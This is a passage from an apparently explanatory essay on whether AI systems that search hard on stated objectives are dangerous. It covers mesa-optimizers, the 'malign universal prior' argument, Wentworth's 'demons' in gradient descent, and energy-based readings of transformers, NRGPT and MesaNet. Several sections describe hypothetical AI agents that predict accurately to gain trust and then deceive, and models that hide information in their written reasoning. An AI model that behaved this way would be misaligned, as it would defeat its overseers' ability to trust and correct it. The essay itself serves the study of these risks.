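He expects real systems to combine the two and rely mostly on amortization, though he says he is highly uncertain. The Go program AlphaGo already used learned networks to suggest promising moves and to evaluate positions without searching to the end of the game. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a 2023 summary of his essay, treats the two kinds as ends of a spectrum for this reason. A hybrid isn't automatically as safe as its amortized part, because if the last step is still to carry out the highest-scoring plan, a learned network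 that suggests good plans makes the search stronger.

### Whether amortized systems stay near their data

Direct optimization is harmless in the case Millidge's formula describes, because more computation can at most bring the answer to the exact posterior, which a perfect amortized network would also produce. The danger he describes requires an objective that gives its highest scores to bad answers, such as a flawed score for actions in the world. Strong search then finds those bad answers, and researchers have measured this over-optimization with learned rewards. So the choice of objective matters at least as much as whether the system optimizes directly.

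The claim about amortized systems depends on how networks generalize. A network's outputs resemble its training solutions when its inputs resemble the training inputs. On other inputs, training may determine very little about its outputs, as the collapsed variance in Mishra and colleagues' test showed. Poor generalization limits how competently a system can act in a strange situation, which rules out some of the cleverest harmful plans but not clumsy ones. A cart that has never seen a worker lying on the floor might also drive over him without any plan.

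Millidge thinks scaling laws could let engineers characterize such behaviour before deployment. A commenter questioned this, because the laws describe performance on data like the training data and nobody can list all the ways a new situation might differ. The commenter agreed that more data and larger models will probably reduce misgeneralization, but said that this is far from predicting it precisely.

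The source of the data also matters. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its own attempts, developers use extra computation largely to produce more attempts. Another commenter pointed out that the unwanted solutions a direct optimizer would find can then enter the dataset, where the amortized system will learn them. Removing them beforehand might be as hard as preventing a direct optimizer from finding them. The policy network in LeCun's design has this problem because it learns from the planner's decisions. If the planner has started to block aisles with pallets, the policy network will learn to block them too.

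Developers can use a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer, to improve a language model's answers in two ways. In rejection sampling, the language model writes, say, 100 answers and the system returns the one with the highest predicted rating. In reinforcement learning, developers train the language model until its first answer gets a high predicted rating. A commenter called the first method direct and the second amortized. Both select for the same score, so amortization moves the optimization pressure on the reward model from test time to training without removing it.

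Millidge's argument is therefore most convincing for systems that imitate a fixed body of human work, and much weaker for systems that learn from their own successes, as the leading language models now do.

His picture of direct optimization is also open to doubt because, as a reply in the forum discussion noted, planning far ahead without feedback is very hard when small prediction errors compound. If each step multiplies an error by 1.5, a one-millimetre error grows to more than three metres after 20 steps. More computation doesn't help much when the world model is that imprecise. Practical planners replan at every step instead, as LeCun's design does. This makes a sudden leap to a brilliant long-term plan less likely, though a planner that keeps correcting itself can still pursue a bad objective for a long time.

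### Direct optimizers inside amortized ones

Millidge concedes that an amortized network may contain a direct optimizer. For some problems, the best way to output the right solution is to search for it at test time, and training might find a network that does so. Its developers would then overestimate how safe the system was and underestimate how far it could generalize. A commenter on "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" observed that the definition of a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like that of a mesa-optimizer. The definitions overlap because Millidge classifies systems by what they do at test time, regardless of where the search came from. Gradient descent on a written energy function and a search learned inside a network both count as direct, although only the learned search would have a target that nobody wrote down.

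He thought that powerful mesa-optimizers would be hard to build inside the networks of 2022. Search takes many steps and has to branch, but these networks had no recurrence, and their forward pass (one trip through the layers from input to output) had a fixed length. Some commenters found this too confident. One wrote that the space of feed-forward networks is large and rich, and that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. Another thought that language models' ability to imitate people who plan was a sign of something close to search inside them. A third replied that learned habits can produce behaviour that looks goal-directed without any search.

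Millidge distinguished search within one forward pass from search spread over several, and architectures have changed most in ways that help search over several passes. Since late 2024, leading companies have released language models trained to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A network with 100 layers performs 100 layers of computation in sequence for each token, or two million over a chain of 20,000 tokens. The model can also write down a possible solution, reject it and return to an earlier idea, which allows the branching that a single pass lacks.

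Recurrent-depth models relax the limit within a single token too. They pass their internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly, and the user can increase the number of repetitions at test time. Their intermediate states are lists of numbers, which people cannot read as they would a written chain of reasoning. Millidge warned, however, that a model could hide information in the wording of a written chain.

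So the premise of a fixed-length computation without recurrence no longer describes many current systems. Millidge had said that his assessment might change if architectures did. The newer architectures remove an obstacle to learned search, but they don't show that training will produce it. Researchers have found signs of planning inside some networks, though how general these are is a separate question.

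### A search that returns an optimizer

Hard search can also produce an optimizer without any neural network training. *Open question*, a short post about circuits, gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past, then uses it to predict the future. The search might return a "daemon", an agent that predicts well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, it may stop predicting honestly and give answers that serve its own goals. The post leaves open whether this is a real problem, but describes the uncertainty itself as concerning.

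Christiano made the argument about the most powerful search over predictors that anyone has defined, which uses the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. The prior gives every program for a Turing machine, an idealized computer, a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. The probability of a string is the total weight of all the programs that print it. To predict what comes after 0101, we compare the probabilities of 01010 and 01011. If the shortest program for 01010 is five bits shorter than the shortest for 01011, it has 32 times the weight, so 0 is the likely continuation. No computer can calculate these probabilities exactly, but the prior is a standard ideal of inductive reasoning. Its criterion, to fit the data and prefer short programs, is completely explicit.

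Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* restates Christiano's argument. The prior penalizes long programs but not slow ones. Suppose the task is to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room. Another could simulate the universe from its beginning and then pick out the typing. The second program is far slower, but it might be shorter, since the starting conditions of a universe may be simpler than those of a room. A third could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants have their own reasons to simulate ours.

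That third program matters because simple rules can produce complicated worlds. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way to read off the output might take about 16 bytes, and he puts the plausible range for such a universe at 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, he thinks it would take about a million bytes to describe a situation in which someone uses the prior for an important decision. These are guesses, but they suggest that the agents take relatively few bytes to specify.

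The agents could work out that their physics is simple, and therefore that their universe has a noticeable weight in the prior. If people elsewhere base decisions on the prior, the agents can influence those decisions through whatever part of their universe a program would read as output. They must first predict accurately to gain weight, but can later change a prediction when doing so benefits them.

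An honest program that simulates our universe must also specify which of countless places the data come from, such as one camera on Earth. This offsets at least some of its apparent advantage of doing the job directly. The agents can concentrate on places where someone is using a favourable version of the prior to decide something important. Xu estimates that this lets them ignore all but one in a million to one in a billion universes, and all but one in a thousand decisions. Together these factors give the agents an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

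Suppose, for illustration, that the honest program is 1,400 bits long and the agents' program is 1,380. The predictor then gives the agents' program 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much weight, and no observation can change this ratio as long as both programs predict the data perfectly. The predictor will therefore still be following the agents when they choose to deceive it. Its answer is then determined by a goal that nobody specified, even though its criterion is explicit and the solver is perfect.

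This argument challenges one reason Bengio and his co-authors give for trusting Scientist AI, which is that a theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits to describe. Xu considers the same objection and replies that the program only needs to contain the physics of a universe, because the inhabitants think of the deceptive strategy themselves.

### Objections to the universal prior argument

*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the agents could not control their universe's output. The program that runs their universe writes its output on a separate tape, which nothing inside the universe can observe. If the program has 80 output instructions, and each may write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or roughly 10³⁸. However intelligent the agents are, they can find no evidence to narrow these down. If they believe that someone is running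 their universe because it predicts well, their safest course is to change nothing.

Christiano answered in the comments that the honest program faces a similar difficulty, because hardly any output rule reads the data from one particular camera. He added that the agents don't need to identify the true rule, because they can cover many rules by, for example, arranging star-sized clumps of matter, controlling extremely energetic events or building a quadrillion cameras. He thinks these signals would match far more of the possible rules than a random camera would. He acknowledged that the camera comes earlier in history and sits in a less crowded world, but considered these advantages small. He called his overall conclusion tentative.

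*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. The universal prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a program can't calculate it or simulate anyone who does. At best they can reason about people who use some practical approximation. But practical methods would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is extremely slow. The agents would therefore influence only a prior that nobody uses. More generally, the post argues that if one candidate understands the whole search well enough to steer it, the search is hardly necessary, since one could ask that candidate instead.

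A commenter replied that understanding a process well enough to influence it often takes much less than running it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit that, without reproducing the whole government. The commenter agreed that a maximally efficient prediction algorithm shouldn't contain daemons, because no daemon could predict better than the alternatives. But the algorithms people build aren't maximally efficient, so they may find better algorithms internally. The post's author was not persuaded, and compared treating the agents' approximation as exact to ignoring the thin layer of air around an aircraft's wing, which changes how the whole wing behaves.

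One could also switch to the speed prior, which penalizes a program by the logarithm of its running time as well as its length. A program that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps loses 100 bits, which would cancel an advantage of 30 or 40. Xu mentions Evan Hubinger's counterargument that penalizing the outer program doesn't guarantee an efficient inner one, because a fast outer program might save time by searching less carefully and accepting a slower program as its result. Xu also suggests choosing the version of the prior at random, for instance by tying it to precise historical details that distant agents would need a lot of computation to simulate.

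Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Xu's post, thinks the problem requires three things, none of them peculiar to the universal prior: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what other universes and their inhabitants would be like. Hypotheses about the AI's own observations must explain why it is observing this particular place, and being in someone's simulation can be a short explanation. Any powerful AI will probably prefer simple explanations, so she would look for a remedy in how its hypotheses refer to the world. Another commenter doubted that a reasoner would let such remote arguments override its concrete motives, given that humans mostly don't.

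The argument seems to be a sound warning about what an explicit criterion can leave unspecified. It provides little evidence about systems that people will build, because it assumes agents with vast amounts of computation, and every practical method limits computation. The simpler worry in *Open question* still applies. A search over programs judges candidates by their past outputs, and an agent can produce the right outputs for its own reasons.

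### Demons in imperfect search

The arguments so far assume a perfect search. John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) describes a problem that arises because real searches are imperfect. It begins with a fable in which a ball rolling down a hilly landscape stands for gradient descent. Some bumps deflect the ball more than others, and the ball tends to end up beside the ones that steer it most effectively. Over time the bumps give way to high walls, which keep the ball in a long, shallow channel and away from steep drops nearby. Wentworth calls such a self-reinforcing pattern a demon. It can arise because gradient descent uses only local information.

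One of his real examples comes from genetics. Natural selection filters small random changes by how well the organism reproduces. Inheritance normally gives each copy of a gene an equal chance of being passed on, but some genes raise their own chance. If a gene on the Y chromosome makes a father have more sons, it can spread even as the population runs short of females, and the species may die out. Similarly, managers can choose actions that make them look good, then change how the company evaluates performance so that looking good becomes even easier.

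Readers asked how a demon differs from an ordinary local minimum, where a search gets stuck because every small step leads uphill. Wentworth answered that the difference is competition among the patterns. No selection occurs when a ball simply stops in the first pit it reaches, but when bumps compete to steer the ball, a second selection process begins that works against the original search. He expects this only in landscapes where a bump that steers the ball now will tend to keep steering it, though he didn't know how to state the conditions quantitatively.

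A forum user then built a toy model of tessellating hills, meaning hills that repeat in a regular pattern. Gradient descent minimizes the function

L(x) = −x₀ + ε × (x₁S₁(x) + … + x₁₆S₁₆(x)).

The first term falls steadily as x₀ increases, so the search should keep increasing x₀ forever. Each S is a fixed pattern of hills made from five random waves, and its strength depends on its own coordinate. With ε = 0.0025, pattern 7 has a strength of zero at x₇ = 0, about 0.16 at x₇ = 63 and 1 at x₇ = 400, where its slopes can be about as steep as the first term's. If pattern 7 deflects the search towards higher x₇, the pattern becomes stronger and deflects the search further.

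The search started with every coordinate at zero and took 5,000 steps of fixed length, with some random noise. For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself, and some of the other coordinates grew rapidly. After about 4,000 steps, the search was stuck in a valley and x₀ had almost stopped rising, although much lower values existed further along.

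The run shows that a fixed, simple function can trap gradient descent through a feedback loop, but not how often this happens, since the designer built in the link between each coordinate and its pattern and described the model as contrived. Readers also disagreed about whether the patterns had competed. One reader reproduced the trap with a single pattern, which had nothing to compete with. The designer found that some random starting values produced no trap, and took this as support for selection. The reader replied that in one such case the ridges ran exactly at right angles to x₀, and that the search might simply catch on the first ridge that doesn't. Nothing in the model plans or represents a goal, so it is not evidence that gradient descent creates agents.

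Computer searches have a remedy that living things and companies don't. Another commenter noted that an algorithm working offline can return to a saved state, restart from a random point or run many copies in parallel, so a demon can delay it but can't trap it permanently. Wentworth expected some version of the problem in any imperfect optimizer, with its form depending on the information the optimizer uses. Restarts help most when someone can tell that the search has stalled, which is easy in the toy model and harder when nobody knows how low the loss could go.

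### Numbers, plans and programs

None of this applies to the thermometer problem. The solver searches over values of θ, and a value such as 1.3 can't predict when a decision will be important or behave differently when it is. The energy also has a single minimum, since its curvature is 2 everywhere, so gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches θ = 1 from any starting point. The same is true of many statistical problems with a few unknowns. The answer to such a problem can't be an agent, although the solver can still fail and the model can still be wrong.

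The argument gets stronger as the candidates become more able to compute. A straight line fitted to past data always extrapolates in the same way, but a policy with memory can respond to signs that nobody is watching, and a general program can model the people who are using it. A list of steering commands for the warehouse cart doesn't compute anything, however hard the planner searches for it. But if one available action is to write and run software, a search over plans becomes partly a search over programs. Millidge's argument applies to simpler candidates than Christiano's does, because even a short list of steering commands can be harmful if it scores well on a bad objective.

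Designers can respond by restricting the hypothesis space, the set of candidates the solver may consider. Suppose the cart must predict where workers will walk. A rule that extends each person's current path in a straight line can't contain an optimizer, but it won't predict that a worker will turn back for a dropped glove. To predict that, the system needs a model of people as having purposes. As such models become richer, they come closer to containing the kind of reasoning the restriction was meant to exclude.

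A limit on size or running time is a compromise that excludes simulated universes but allows candidates that do a moderate amount of computation. Some of these might still be optimizers, so *Open question* asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a task would be free of daemons. If it would, developers might be able to avoid deceptive candidates by penalizing computation, provided that the search for small circuits was itself safe.

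## The case that the two kinds cannot be cleanly separated

LeCun and Millidge disagree about whether it is safe to search hard on a stated objective, but both assume that people can tell when a system is doing so, which some research makes less obvious. Several recent papers describe the ordinary forward pass of a transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, as descent on an energy function that its designers never wrote down. Other researchers build networks whose layers run a textbook solver on a problem learned during training. If these descriptions are right, whether a system "optimizes a known criterion" may be a matter of degree, or may depend on how it is described.

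### Softmax attention as a step downhill

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and changes these vectors layer by layer. In the attention part of a layer, each token takes in information from others. Let z be the vector that the layer is updating and h₁, …, h_N the vectors it can draw on. The layer gives each hᵢ a score, zᵀW_QᵀW_K hᵢ, using two matrices that come from training. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

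pᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ/T) / (exp(score₁/T) + … + exp(score_N/T)).

The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. Finally, the layer uses a third learned matrix, W_V, to update the vector:

z ← z + p₁W_V h₁ + … + p_N W_V h_N.

This calculation contains no energy, but Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, construct one that fits it. They treat z as a particle attached by a spring to each of the points Wh₁, …, Wh_N, where W is a matrix. The energy of each spring is Eᵢ = ½‖z − Whᵢ‖². To combine the springs, they use the Helmholtz free energy from physics,

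F = −T log(exp(−E₁/T) + … + exp(−E_N/T)),

which is low when z is close to at least some of the points.

They then assume that z and all the points Whᵢ have the same length ρ. This simplifies each spring's energy to ρ² − zᵀWhᵢ, so the exponentials in F become those in the softmax, apart from a constant factor. If W = W_QᵀW_K, the slope of F with respect to z is −(p₁Wh₁ + … + p_N Wh_N), with exactly the softmax weights. A gradient step of size η adds η times the expression in brackets to z. This is the attention update if W_V = ηW. (The paper has W_V = ηTW, but the T cancels when one takes the derivative.)

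For example, let Wh₁ = (1, 0), Wh₂ = (0, 1) and z = (1, 0), with T and η both 1. The scores are 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the update moves z to (1.73, 0.27). Scaling this vector back to length 1 gives (0.99, 0.15), and the free energy falls from −0.31 to −0.35. Without the rescaling it would rise to about 0.1, so the decrease depends on the assumption about lengths. Some large transformers normalize the vectors they compare, which nearly satisfies that assumption.

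The requirement that W_V be a multiple of W_QᵀW_K is harder to satisfy, because real transformers learn W_V separately. Each layer also has its own matrices and therefore its own energy. Learning W_V separately breaks the match with the energy, but it also seems to be useful. Ren and colleagues suggest that it may let a model find a better path. When they removed W_V from one of their attention designs, the model performed worse, and they concluded that this matrix is essential to what the model can express.

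### How little an energy description can show

*YuriiFormer* (Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2026) extends the description to whole layers. Besides attention, a transformer layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. The paper assigns attention an interaction energy, the sum of exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) over all pairs of token vectors, and assigns the MLP a potential energy for each token. Under this description, an ordinary transformer alternates between gradient steps on the two energies.

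This suggested an improvement based on Nesterov's method, which speeds up gradient descent by keeping a running velocity and measuring the slope slightly ahead of the current position. Zimin and colleagues built the same scheme into the layers. On a collection of web text, it reduced prediction loss from 2.990 to 2.920 for a 12-layer model and from 2.758 to 2.702 for a 24-layer model.

In *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers*, Gai, Huang and Wu (2026) tried a wider range of optimizers. Their best design reduced the loss on the same kind of text from 3.008 to 2.934, and simple momentum (a running velocity) alone reduced it to 2.945. Preconditioning, which rescales a step differently in different directions, didn't help without momentum; the losses were 3.015 and 3.033. The best design also had about 163 million parameters, compared with 124 million for the ordinary transformer.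 On a smaller collection of children's stories, an ordinary transformer widened to the same size closed only about 40% of the gap, so most of the gain there came from the design.

The comparison with optimizers has been useful to engineers, but that doesn't mean ordinary transformers minimize anything. A running velocity might help a network carry information between layers even if there is no energy to minimize. Gai and colleagues attribute the gain to how small changes spread through the layers. Zimin and colleagues say they don't view transformers as consistently minimizing or maximizing a fixed energy, and call optimization algorithms "design analogies rather than literal solvers".

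It is not even settled whether attention lowers or raises the interaction energy. Gai and colleagues write attention as a step that lowers it, whereas earlier work cited by Zimin and colleagues describes a simplified form of attention as raising it. The learned matrix W_V can make tokens attract or repel each other, so either account could fit some layers.

Energy descriptions are also easy to produce. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never rises as a system runs. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) explains that, given such a function, one can always choose a way of measuring distance that makes the system follow the function's steepest descent, except at the points where the system comes to rest. This works because the steepest direction depends on how one measures distance.

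Suppose a number x moves towards zero at a speed equal to its size. This is ordinary gradient descent on x²/2. Away from zero, it is also gradient descent on x⁴ if one multiplies squared distances by 4x². The motion of x therefore doesn't determine which of the two is the objective. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (2014) finds the same ambiguity in networks whose members move towards agreement, because these networks generally have several gradient structures.

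The YuriiFormer description already uses this freedom. The ordinary gradient of its interaction energy lacks the softmax denominator, which a special measure of distance supplies. With no restrictions, one could say that every 12-layer network minimizes the number of layers it has left to run, which is true but doesn't help predict what the network will do. An energy description is more informative if researchers fix the energy and the measure of distance first, then find that trained networks follow them.

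### A test for gradients

It is a much stronger claim that an update performs ordinary gradient descent on one fixed energy, and calculus provides a test for it. An update is the gradient of some smooth function, up to a constant factor, only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric. Each entry of this matrix measures how one component of the update changes with one component of the state. If the update is a gradient, the entries are second derivatives of the energy, which are the same whichever order they are taken in. Conversely, if the matrix is symmetric everywhere in Euclidean space, the update is the gradient of some function.

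The map (x, y) ↦ (−y/2, x/2) rotates a point a quarter turn around zero and halves its distance to zero. Starting at (8, 0), it goes to (0, 4), (−2, 0), (0, −1) and (0.5, 0), and it converges to zero from any starting point. The update is the new point minus the old one, (−x − y/2, x/2 − y), and its derivatives are as follows.

| | With respect to x | With respect to y |
|---|---|---|
| First component | −1 | −1/2 |
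| Second component | 1/2 | −1 |

The two off-diagonal entries differ, so the update is not the gradient of any function. If it were a gradient step of size 1 on an energy E, the slope of E would be x + y/2 in the x direction and y − x/2 in the y direction. Differentiating the first by y gives 1/2 and differentiating the second by x gives −1/2, but the two results would be equal if E existed.

Yet the squared distance from zero falls at every step, from 64 to 16, 4, 1 and 0.25. Half of the gradient's length goes into sideways movement that the squared distance doesn't explain, but someone who measured only the squared distance might conclude that the map was doing gradient descent on it.

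One can still write the update as a matrix times a gradient. With E = (x² + y²)/2, the gradient is (x, y) and the update is −η(x, y), where η has rows (1, 1/2) and (−1/2, 1). According to *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, a continuous system with a suitably well-behaved Lyapunov function can generally take this form. But a frictionless pendulum can too, even though it swings at constant energy and doesn't minimize anything.

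The test also shows why the construction for attention needs its condition on W_V. With the other tokens held fixed, the derivatives of one attention head's update form the matrix W_V C Wᵀ/T, where C is the covariance of the vectors hᵢ under the softmax weights. This matrix is symmetric if W_V = ηW. If W is invertible, no other choice of W_V makes it symmetric for every context. A trained layer whose W_V is not a multiple of W may still update z in useful ways, but it isn't doing ordinary gradient descent on any function of z.

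Language models add a further difficulty because each token's update can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. This makes the update's derivative matrix asymmetric. An ordinary gradient has a symmetric derivative matrix, so no single energy for the whole sequence can have this update as its gradient, although each token could have its own energy.

### NRGPT

*NRGPT* (Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) gives each token its own energy by design. The energy has one term for attention and one for the MLP, and its gradient closely resembles a transformer layer, which the model applies repeatedly. Each step moves a token by −η times the gradient of its energy, where η is a matrix, called the inference rate, that can be learned. In Energy-Based Transformers, by contrast, a standard transformer outputs the energy.

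They then prove when the energy must fall. If the model doesn't normalize its vectors, the symmetric part of η, (η + ηᵀ)/2, must be positive semidefinite, which means it never turns a downhill direction into an uphill one. The rest of η can add any amount of rotation. The quarter-turn map meets this condition because the symmetric part of its η is the identity matrix.

The proof treats the change in energy as the slope times the distance moved, which is accurate only for small steps. The map (x, y) ↦ (−2y, 2x) also meets the condition, since it differs only in having more rotation, but it quadruples the squared distance at every step. Taking less than 0.4 of each step would make the distance shrink. So for a network that takes a few large steps, the condition doesn't guarantee descent unless someone also checks the step size.

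Most transformers normalize their vectors, which makes the condition stricter. The matrix η must be a positive multiple of the scale factors in the normalization, unless η varies with the token's state, which makes it a network itself. Even when this condition is met, a token's energy is certain to fall only after all the earlier tokens have stopped changing, because their changes also alter its energy.

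To test this, Dehmamy and colleagues trained a model on nested arithmetic problems, with η fixed at the identity, and ran it for 30 steps. In every run they examined, the final energy was lower than the initial energy, although the energies of individual tokens rose and fell along the way.

The NRGPT paper also reports that the conditions for descent don't necessarily lead to the best models. Without them, a model can learn its own way of moving around the energy landscape, including uphill. Among models with about 125 million parameters, NRGPT, which is built from energy gradients, had a higher validation loss on web text (3.30) than a transformer that also reuses a single layer (3.08) and a standard transformer (2.93). Reusing a layer explains some of the gap to the standard transformer, but not the gap to the other recurrent model. When the two recurrent models had equally long token vectors,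 their losses were almost the same, at 3.47 and 3.45. NRGPT needed between one and two times as much computation per layer.

A falling energy also doesn't mean that the answer is improving by any standard people care about, because training requires only that the state after a fixed number of steps predicts the next token. Dehmamy and colleagues suggest that developers could add terms to steer the model away from undesirable outputs, much like LeCun's guardrail costs. They imagine that these terms would resist malicious prompts better than current safeguards, but they haven't tested the idea. Such a term would have to refer to the network's internal vectors, so Byrnes's worry about variables that keep changing during training also applies.

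### MesaNet

MesaNet more clearly contains solvers, because its layers run one. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) designed it in *MESANET* as an alternative to transformers, whose attention needs more computation for each new token as the text gets longer. They kept the rest of the transformer but replaced attention with a layer that has a fixed-size memory.

For each token i, the layer computes a key kᵢ, a value vᵢ and a query qᵢ. At token t, it looks for the matrix Φ that best predicts the values so far from their keys:

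Φₜ = argmin over Φ of ½ Σ wᵢ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ½ Tr(ΦΛΦᵀ),

where the sum runs over tokens 1 to t. The first part is weighted least squares, the same method that fits a line to data. The weight wᵢ depends on how strongly the layer takes in token i and how much it has forgotten since. The second part is a regularizer, a penalty on large entries in Φ, and the diagonal matrix Λ sets its strength. The layer's output is Φₜqₜ, the value it predicts for the current query.

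This problem has one exact solution, Φₜ = Gₜ(Hₜ + Λ)⁻¹, where Gₜ is the weighted sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ and Hₜ is the weighted sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ. The layer can update both sums as each token arrives, so it doesn't need to store earlier tokens. Suppose the keys 1 and 2 came with the values 2 and 4, both weights are 1, and Λ = 1. Then G = 10 and H = 5, so Φ = 10/6, and the output for a query of 3 is 5. Without the regularizer, Φ would be 2, so the layer would double the query and return 6.

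The layer avoids inverting a matrix by solving (Hₜ + Λ)q* = qₜ with the conjugate gradient method, then returns Gₜq*. The method improves a guess for q* step by step, choosing each direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. It can run for a fixed number of steps or stop when the remaining error falls below a chosen tolerance.

The layer moves gradually from attention to optimization as the number of steps increases. With zero steps, q* is the original query, and the layer becomes gated linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax. In the example, it would return 10 × 3 = 30. Linear attention is equivalent to taking one gradient step per token on a different loss, and a related model, DeltaNet, takes one step per token on the squared error of the latest pair. MesaNet instead solves the whole least-squares problem at every token.

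Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNet models with 140 million, 440 million and one billion parameters. They trained the largest on 50 billion tokens, with 30 solver steps at each layer. Its average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.79 on six collections of text. This roughly matched a transformer of the same size and was slightly better than the 13.87 of Gated DeltaNet, a strong competitor with a fixed-size memory. MesaNet predicted better than the transformer early in a text and worse later on. It scored 41.8% on tasks that required recalling details from the text, compared with 40.5% for the best competing recurrent model and 52.3% for the transformer. But it beat the transformer at unscrambling words from examples, by 10.1% to 7.0%.

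With the stopping rule's tolerance set to 10⁻⁴, the trained model averaged about 9 steps instead of 30 and performed as well as before. In each layer, one or two heads (units that each solve their own problem) needed more steps as the text got longer. Giving every head the same smaller number of steps therefore hurt predictions, especially late in the text.

Even so, a layer that takes k solver steps needs roughly k times as much arithmetic as simple linear attention. The designers call this MesaNet's biggest shortcoming. In their tests, it generated text about as fast as similar models, because moving data in and out of memory took more time than the arithmetic.

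In MesaNet, people wrote the squared error, the regularizer and the solver, but training determines how to compute the keys, values and weights that go into the problem. One head might learn to predict each word from the word before it, while another might fit a relation with no name. Von Oswald and colleagues relate this design to mesa-optimization, with the difference that training discovers the objectives "though not the optimizers themselves". MesaNet's layers therefore belong in the bottom left cell of the earlier table, because people wrote the procedure and the criterion is largely learned.

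Solving each layer's problem exactly doesn't make the network as a whole optimize an objective that people specified. Each solution only feeds into the next layer, and several MLPs transform the results along the way. The network could in principle also learn its own search that uses the least-squares layers as parts.

Layers designed as optimizers can also have simpler descriptions. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) examines layers that supposedly learn to store key-value pairs while they run. It reports several kinds of behaviour that contradict this account, and shows that a broad class of such layers is equivalent to a learned form of linear attention. This description makes it possible to simplify the layers and compute them in parallel. MesaNet's output can similarly be described as gated linear attention applied to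 the adjusted query q*, but computing q* still requires a solver, so this description still involves optimization.

### Criteria that people fixed beforehand

Someone can accept all these results and still keep the original distinction. They can reply that, for safety, whether people fixed the criterion beforehand and can read it matters more than whether some energy describes the system. An energy that researchers find in a finished transformer doesn't meet this standard, since training set its parameters and nobody chose it because low values were desirable. The transformer also never computes this energy, so it isn't the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires. The same goes for the 2023 experiments in which small transformers learned to carry out gradient descent on examples in their input, unless someone can find the objective inside the trained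 network.

In practice, an engineer who changes the warehouse cart's penalty knows what the change is for. In the small MesaNet example, raising Λ from 1 to 5 predictably lowers the output from 5 to 3. In a full model, the same change would make each layer's fitted map smaller, but nobody could tell from the equation how this would affect the text the model writes.

How worrying a learned objective is also depends on what the solver is choosing. A MesaNet layer searches over matrices that turn keys into values, and these matrices, like the thermometer's θ, can't make plans. Its learned objective is therefore less worrying than a learned objective for actions would be, even though both fall in the same cell of the table.

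This defence works well at the extremes but leaves a wide range of cases between them unsettled. A person can read the thermometer's entire energy function. NRGPT's energy also has a short formula that people wrote before training, but the version that matched the other recurrent model on web text contains about 90 million learned numbers, so reading the formula doesn't reveal which continuations of a sentence will have low energy.

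## Whether the solver really optimizes the stated objective

Even a formula that people can read in full, such as the thermometer's energy, predicts a system's answers only if the solver gets close to the optimum. Common solvers provably do this under certain conditions. Many trained systems don't meet those conditions but still give good answers, because training adjusts the learned parts of the objective or the solver until a run that stops too early still produces the right answer, which means the objective no longer describes the system's answers.

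### What the theory promises

Gradient descent lowers a smooth function at every step if the steps are small enough. Here, smooth means that the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. A step of size η then lowers the function by at least η(1 − Lη/2) times the squared length of the gradient, which is positive when η is below 2/L and the gradient isn't zero. The thermometer energy has slope 2θ − 2, so L is 2 and any step size below 1 works. This is why a step size of 0.25 converged while a step size of 1 made the guesses jump back and forth. The result guarantees descent but doesn't limit how many steps it takes, and on a function with several local minima the descent can end in a poor one.

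MCMC reaches its target distribution only in the long run. Most of the energy models below use a version called Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step:

θ ← θ − (ε²/2) × slope + ε × noise.

The noise is a fresh draw from N(0, 1) at each step. On the thermometer energy with ε² = 0.5, the update becomes θ ← 0.5θ + 0.5 + 0.71 × noise. Starting from 0, the average value of θ is 0.5 after one step and 0.75 after two, so short runs stay too close to the start. With more steps, the variance converges to 2/3 instead of the posterior's 1/2, because steps of this size add slightly too much noise. An accept-or-reject test like the one in Metropolis-Hastings removes this error. Smaller steps only reduce it, and the run takes longer. With ε² = 0.02, the final variance is 0.505, but the average needs about 230 steps to cover 99% of the distance to 1, compared with seven at ε²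 = 0.5.

Fixed-point iteration converges if the map is a contraction, as Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, explain. A map f is a contraction if there is a number r below 1 such that, for any two points,

‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖ ≤ r‖z₁ − z₂‖.

Such a map has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly leads there from any start. Each round multiplies the error by r or less. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes ten rounds if r is 0.5, as in the thermometer update, but it can take 66 rounds if r is 0.9 and 688 if r is 0.99. The theorem concerns only where the iteration ends, and convergence is just as certain when the fixed point is a bad answer.

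### An energy fitted to two steps

Suppose the energy is (θ − m)², where m is learned, and the right answer is 1. The solver starts at 0 and takes two gradient steps of size 0.25. Each step covers half the remaining distance to m, so the guesses are m/2 and then 3m/4. Training adjusts m until the final guess is 1, which gives m = 4/3.

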